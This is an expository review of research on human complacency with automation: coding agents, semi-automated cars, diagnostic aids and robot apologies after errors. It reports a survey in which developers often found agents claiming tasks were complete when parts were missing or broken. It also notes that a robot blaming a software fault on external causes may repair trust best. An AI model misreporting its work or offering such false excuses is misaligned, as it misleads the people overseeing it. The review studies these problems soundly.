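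Skill in Python, the programming language used in the tasks, seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, while people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that if using AI makes people less skilled, it could also make them worse at supervising it.

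People may keep following bad advice if nobody tells them it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five difficult reasoning questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer in some groups and for the wrong answer in others.

When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant later persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 percent for the reliable assistant and 48 percent for the unreliable one. Reliance tended to start high and fall when people saw mistakes, whereas trust built up gradually in many driving studies.

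These questions were hard to check. In a trial run, students answered only 47 percent of them correctly, although each had two possible answers. Developers get some of the feedback these participants lacked, because they can often run a program and see whether it works. But a program with a security flaw can still run normally, and the developer may not discover the flaw for months.

### When the machine can ask for help

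The computer in the 1993 experiments gave no sign when it missed a fault, so people had to keep looking at the gauges. A coding agent can stop to ask which of two approaches the user prefers, or to request a password it doesn't have. If it stops at the right moments, the user can safely do other things in between.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues, however, found that the agent asked questions in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The studies had different users and may have counted questions differently.

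An agent's questions differ from its permission requests. Permission requests usually follow a fixed rule, such as asking before every shell command, so most of them concern safe actions. They can therefore produce the same cry-wolf effect as false alarms. An agent asks about a vague instruction when it needs information, and the user can't answer by clicking "yes".

Developers seem to want agents to pause like this more often. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, and 65 percent wanted it to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

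People may come to rely on an agent's silence, as they do with an alarm. If an agent usually asks good questions, its user has reason to relax when it asks none, but it may be silent because it has completely misunderstood the task. In the same survey, 41 percent of developers said they often found agents reporting a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. Similarly, nothing prompted participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues to look again for the hidden mistakes.

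An agent that can ask for help can flag doubtful cases. Users still have to find the mistakes it makes without warning, which are likely to be rarer and harder to spot.

Little is known about how people's answers to an agent's questions change over months. Someone might give a detailed reply in the first week and a few words by the tenth. If the agent always marks one option as recommended, choosing it could become as automatic as approving a command.

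## What brings reliance back into line

A warning, a staged failure or a spell of manual control might make a complacent person check a machine more carefully. Researchers have tested these remedies and several others, mostly over periods ranging from an hour or two to two weeks. The goal is for people to check as much as the machine's mistakes justify.

### Cars that announce their limits

Nkusi and colleagues used their two simulator studies in Munich to test whether drivers supervise a partially automated car differently if it regularly hands back control. They thought the handovers might remind drivers that the car can't manage everything, or might instead teach them to wait for a warning rather than watch the road, much as an operator assumes all is well while an alarm is silent.

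The car in the first study never announced a limit, while the one in the second reached five on every trip, for example at certain junctions, beside a post van or in heavy rain. Four seconds before the system switched off, the driver got a message and a sound as a signal to take over. Everyone drove the 25-minute city commute five times, one or two days apart, with a quiz and videos on a tablet within reach.

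About 19 minutes into the last trip, both groups faced the same failure without warning. The car approached a construction barrier in its lane and did not respond to a 10 km/h sign 50 metres before the barrier, while the display still showed the system as active. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.79 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

| | No announced limits | Announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
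| Average trust score over the five trips | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Of those, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had experienced the limits reacted significantly sooner. If one driver were picked at random from each group, the one who had experienced the limits would react first about 67 percent of the time (confidence interval 51 to 84 percent). The counts of close approaches and collisions are much weaker evidence, because differences as small as 8 against 4 and 2 against 1 could easily be due to chance.

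#### Did the limits make the difference?

Nkusi and colleagues conclude that announced limits calibrate trust, sustain monitoring and improve how drivers intervene. The trust scores barely support this, because the gap between the groups existed before the first trip and did not change significantly from trip to trip. If the handovers had lowered trust, the gap should have grown as drivers experienced more of them, although a study of 45 people could miss a modest change.

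The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. They ran the first study from March to May 2024 and the second from September to November. In the limits group, 35 percent drove every day, compared with 14 percent of the other group, and regular drivers might react faster to a barrier whatever their automated car had done before. But fewer people in the limits group had taken part in a simulator study before (35 against 64 percent), and this lack of experience, if it had any effect, would probably have slowed the group down.

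The evidence on monitoring is also mixed. The limits group looked at the instrument panel more, but both groups spent about 20 percent of the time looking away from the road. The limits group may have watched the panel because the next handover message would appear there. Watching it would not have helped them at the barrier, since the panel showed nothing wrong. Long glances away from the road seemed rarer in the limits group, but the researchers did not test this difference statistically.

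Practice could explain the faster reactions. Drivers in the limits group had taken over from the car at least 20 times before they reached the barrier. They had also steered around a post van, which is similar to avoiding a barrier. They may have become quicker at taking over without watching the road any more closely.

The handovers continued until the last trip, so the studies can't show how long any benefit would last without them. This matters because cars will probably reach their limits less often as they improve, and Nkusi and colleagues warn that the remaining failures could then become more dangerous. A follow-up study could assign drivers at random, stop the handovers for half of the limits group after a week, and stage the failure a month later.

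### Warning drivers who look away

Both Munich groups also had a gaze monitor. Its five-second limit on single glances away from the road comes from a United Nations regulation on driver assistance, and its limit of ten seconds' total glance time in any 30 seconds comes from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars. Many older systems check only whether the driver is holding the wheel.

Drivers looked away no more on the fifth trip than on the first. The monitor may be the reason, but all of them drove with it, so the studies can't show what difference it made.

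The rules also permit some dangerous glances. Suppose a driver who has been watching the road looks down just as the car passes the 10 km/h sign, then looks up 4.9 seconds later. The monitor gives no warning, and at 30 km/h the driver has only 0.9 seconds left before the barrier.

Nkusi and colleagues suggest that monitors should also track how many of a driver's glances last longer than a lower threshold, such as one second, and adapt their warnings to the driver's behaviour. This could catch risky habits earlier, but a very sensitive monitor would also interrupt attentive drivers, who might learn to ignore it.

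Drivers might also learn to satisfy the monitor, as Tesla drivers learned to do within a month with a steering-wheel sensor. Tracking drivers' eyes tests attention more directly than sensing their hands, but drivers can look at the road while thinking about something else.

### Experiencing failures in training

Training can include failures that would be too dangerous or too rare to wait for at work. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), using the simulated space capsule, whose aid raises alarms and diagnoses faults. They told all participants that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training.

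Participants then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The first time it missed a fault, 80 percent of those who had only heard about failures overlooked the fault too, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced them. The second time, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. Those who had only heard about failures had caught up after experiencing a single miss.

The effect was very specific. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the experiment, 74 percent of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which people who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system more while the alarm was silent. Training therefore needs to include each kind of failure that people will have to catch.

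#### How long one failure lasts

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), measured the effect of a single wrong diagnosis over two hours. They gave 88 engineering students a highly reliable aid and warned them to check every diagnosis. For half the students, the first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either five correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours before giving a wrong one.

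Among those who worked for two hours, students who had experienced the early failure checked 97.4 percent of the readings needed to verify correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. This gap did not shrink significantly during the session. The early-failure group's trust recovered slowly but did not reach the other group's level before the final failure.

The table shows how many students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

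| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No early failure | Early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, an early failure reduced these errors from 20 to 4.5 percent. The two errors after 20 correct diagnoses might mean that the protection was fading, but they could also be chance. Among students without an early failure, errors did not increase with more good experience, although the idea of learned carelessness predicts that they would. Two hours may be too short for such a habit to form.

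These results qualify the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Experiencing a wrong diagnosis reduced the bias much more than a warning alone, though it did not eliminate it. No participant returned weeks later for another test, so it is unclear how often people would need to repeat the training.

#### Telling drivers about limits

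Explaining a car's limits to drivers is easier than staging situations that reveal them, but drivers may not act on what they learn. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*, ran two experiments with 60 drivers each. Every kind of training improved drivers' knowledge of the car's systems, and training with feedback improved it most. But when the drivers then used a simulator, they found no evidence that any kind of training made drivers significantly better at switching a system off where it would not work reliably. Every driver received some training, so the experiments can't show how untrained drivers would have done.

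*Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared owners' manuals, simulator practice and a short illustrated guide on a tablet as ways to train drivers. The 36 participants were middle-aged and older drivers with no experience of vehicle automation. Those who used the tablet guide scored higher on a quiz than those who read the manuals. On real roads, they switched on adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance about 1.4 times as often.

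The researchers interpret more frequent use as safer use, but we can't tell that from the number of activations alone, because drivers who use a system more often may have stopped underusing it or may be using it where it doesn't work.

Knowledge of a system's limits also fades. In research by Beggiato and colleagues that the same paper cites, drivers tended to forget the limits of adaptive cruise control that they never encountered. They might forget a lesson about heavy snow, for example, over a summer of good weather.

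Short reminders in the car could help, if drivers pay attention to them. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) describes a test in which drivers on a 107-mile route could play interactive training messages at preset places. More than 80 percent of those offered the messages completed most or all of them. The researchers did not test whether the messages improved driving.

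### Handing the task back for a while

Another remedy is to switch the automation off for a short time. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people monitored automated engine gauges while doing two other tasks, over three 30-minute sessions. In the first 40 minutes, they detected few of the automation's failures. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, people took over only if they had been monitoring poorly. Both groups then caught significantly more failures than a group whose automation had stayed on.

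The improvement appeared in the roughly 40 minutes that remained, and participants were not followed after that. Doing the task may remind people what a fault looks like, show them how often faults occur, or relieve the boredom of watching. If boredom is the main problem, a different activity or a rest might work just as well.

How long the improvement lasts matters because more faults are missed under manual control. Suppose automation catches 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, and the person catches a third of the other two, for a total of about 14.7. Working alone, the person catches only 12, so a manual block lets about 2.7 more faults through. If the person afterwards catches 60 percent of the automation's failures instead of a third, they gain about 0.5 faults per block. The improvement would have to last five blocks, or 50 minutes, to make up for the extra faults missed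 in the manual block.

These numbers are made up, and all faults are counted as equally serious. They show why a designer might hand the task back only to people who are monitoring poorly, or hand it back when mistakes would do little harm. For instance, a pilot could fly by hand in clear weather with a colleague watching.

### Showing how sure the machine is

A machine that shows its confidence can help people decide what to check. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 diagnoses, 50 of which are wrong. It marks 100 diagnoses as doubtful, including 40 of the wrong ones. Someone who checks only those 100 can find 40 mistakes, whereas checking 100 at random would find about five.

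The other 900 diagnoses still contain ten mistakes, or one in 90. People now have good reason to check these diagnoses less, so they will probably miss most of the ten. Whether the display helps so depends on how much harm these high-confidence mistakes do. A display that showed high confidence in nearly all the wrong diagnoses would be worse than none if it led people to stop checking.

The likelihood alarms that Bustamante and Bliss tested are simple displays of this kind. They improved people's responses, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would still attend to the different levels after a month of use.

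The announced limits in the Munich simulator also gave drivers some of this information, but only whether the system was available or not. When the system made a mistake at the barrier, the display still showed it as active until the driver intervened.

### Repairing trust after an error

The remedies so far are mostly meant to keep people from relying too much on a machine. Research on trust repair usually starts with the opposite problem, where people stop trusting a robot after it makes a mistake.

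*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples of what a robot could tell someone after a wrong delivery. A short explanation is "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery". In a longer one, the robot blames a smudge on its cameras and adds that a staff member has cleaned the lens. The robot could also apologise and promise not to repeat the mistake, or deny responsibility.

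*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six elements that an apology can combine: regret, an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility, an offer to put things right, a promise and a request for forgiveness. People most commonly express regret and explain the cause.

According to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), combining an explanation with an apology is among the most effective ways for a robot to repair trust, and detailed explanations work better than general ones. But *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes the results as mixed, possibly because they depend on the severity and type of error, how humanlike the robot is, and when it responds.

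#### When the robot fails again

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trust as errors accumulate. In an experiment by Esterwood and Robert, none of the repair strategies brought trust back to its level before the first error. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the robot kept making mistakes, so trust may not have had enough time to recover between them.

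Promises are especially risky. In a study cited in *Oops, I Did It Again*, trust fell more when a robot promised to improve and then failed again than when it had not responded to its first failure. A broken promise gives people reason to doubt both the robot's ability to do the task and what it tells them about its future performance.

*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* adds that trust can easily fall below its starting level after a violation, and that rebuilding it takes a larger increase than building it did. Failures also tend to change trust more than successes do, so a robot that errs often may never regain the trust it loses. These findings describe how trust changes from one error to the next and don't show whether an apology still has any effect a month later.

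#### Restored trust and correct trust

Most of this research counts higher trust as success, but an apology doesn't make a robot more reliable. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* cites a study by Hamacher and colleagues in which a faulty robot that apologised and expressed regret received trust ratings similar to those of one that had not failed. If the faulty robot is more likely to fail in future, people should trust it less.

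Suppose a delivery robot finds the right room 80 percent of the time, but its users expect 90 percent. After a mistake, they lower their expectation to 80 percent, the correct figure. An apology that raises it back to 90 percent restores their trust but makes it less accurate. But if a dirty lens caused most of the errors, and cleaning it raises the success rate to 95 percent, the same rise in trust makes it more accurate.

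An explanation can help people calibrate their trust if it is true and helps them predict the next mistake. Someone who knows that a smudged lens causes errors can check the lens. But the most persuasive explanation may not be the true one. *When Robots Say No* describes a study by Bai and Chen in which blaming external factors repaired trust best. A company that cares only about trust ratings would therefore have a reason to blame a software fault on something external, such as a building's confusing room numbers.

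Lower trust is not necessarily more accurate. In the Munich studies, the car with announced limits could do less than the other car, so less trust was warranted in some situations. But nobody knows which questionnaire score would have been right for either car. The faster reactions at the barrier are better evidence of improvement than the difference between trust scores of 3.54 and 3.21.

### Beliefs, attention and the cost of checking

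The remedies work in different ways, which a simple rule can illustrate. Checking is worthwhile when:

chance of a mistake × harm prevented by catching it > cost of the check

Suppose an aid is wrong once in 200 times, following its wrong advice costs $100, and a check that always finds the mistake costs $1. Each check prevents an average loss of 50 cents, so checking every time is not worthwhile.

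Failure training changes how likely people think a mistake is. If someone comes to believe that the aid is wrong once in 50 times, a check seems to be worth $2 and they will start checking everything, which in this example wastes effort. Training that includes many failures carries this risk. Training with two missed alarms in ten faults may teach people well what a missed alarm looks like but give them a poor idea of how often a real system misses one. Apologies and explanations also change beliefs, usually by increasing trust.

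A gaze monitor adds a penalty for looking away, but doesn't change the chance of a mistake or the effort of checking. It can therefore work on a driver who wrongly believes that the car never fails. Its effect may disappear when the warnings stop, because the driver has learned nothing new about the car. Temporary manual control also draws attention back to the task, but it may also change people's beliefs if they see more faults than they expected.

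A confidence display changes people's beliefs about each piece of advice separately. If the aid marks a case where it has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, checking that case is worth $10, and the person can skip checks in safer cases. The display reduces the total cost of checking without making people underrate the aid.

Designers can also make each check easier. In the space capsule, each reading disappeared ten seconds after a participant clicked on it. If showing the relevant readings beside each diagnosis cut the cost of a check to 20 cents, checking every diagnosis would be worthwhile even at the true error rate. Automated review of a coding agent's actions goes further by handling many of the checks for the user.

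Making checks easier helps only if people take in what they see. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had already opened every reading they needed to reject it.
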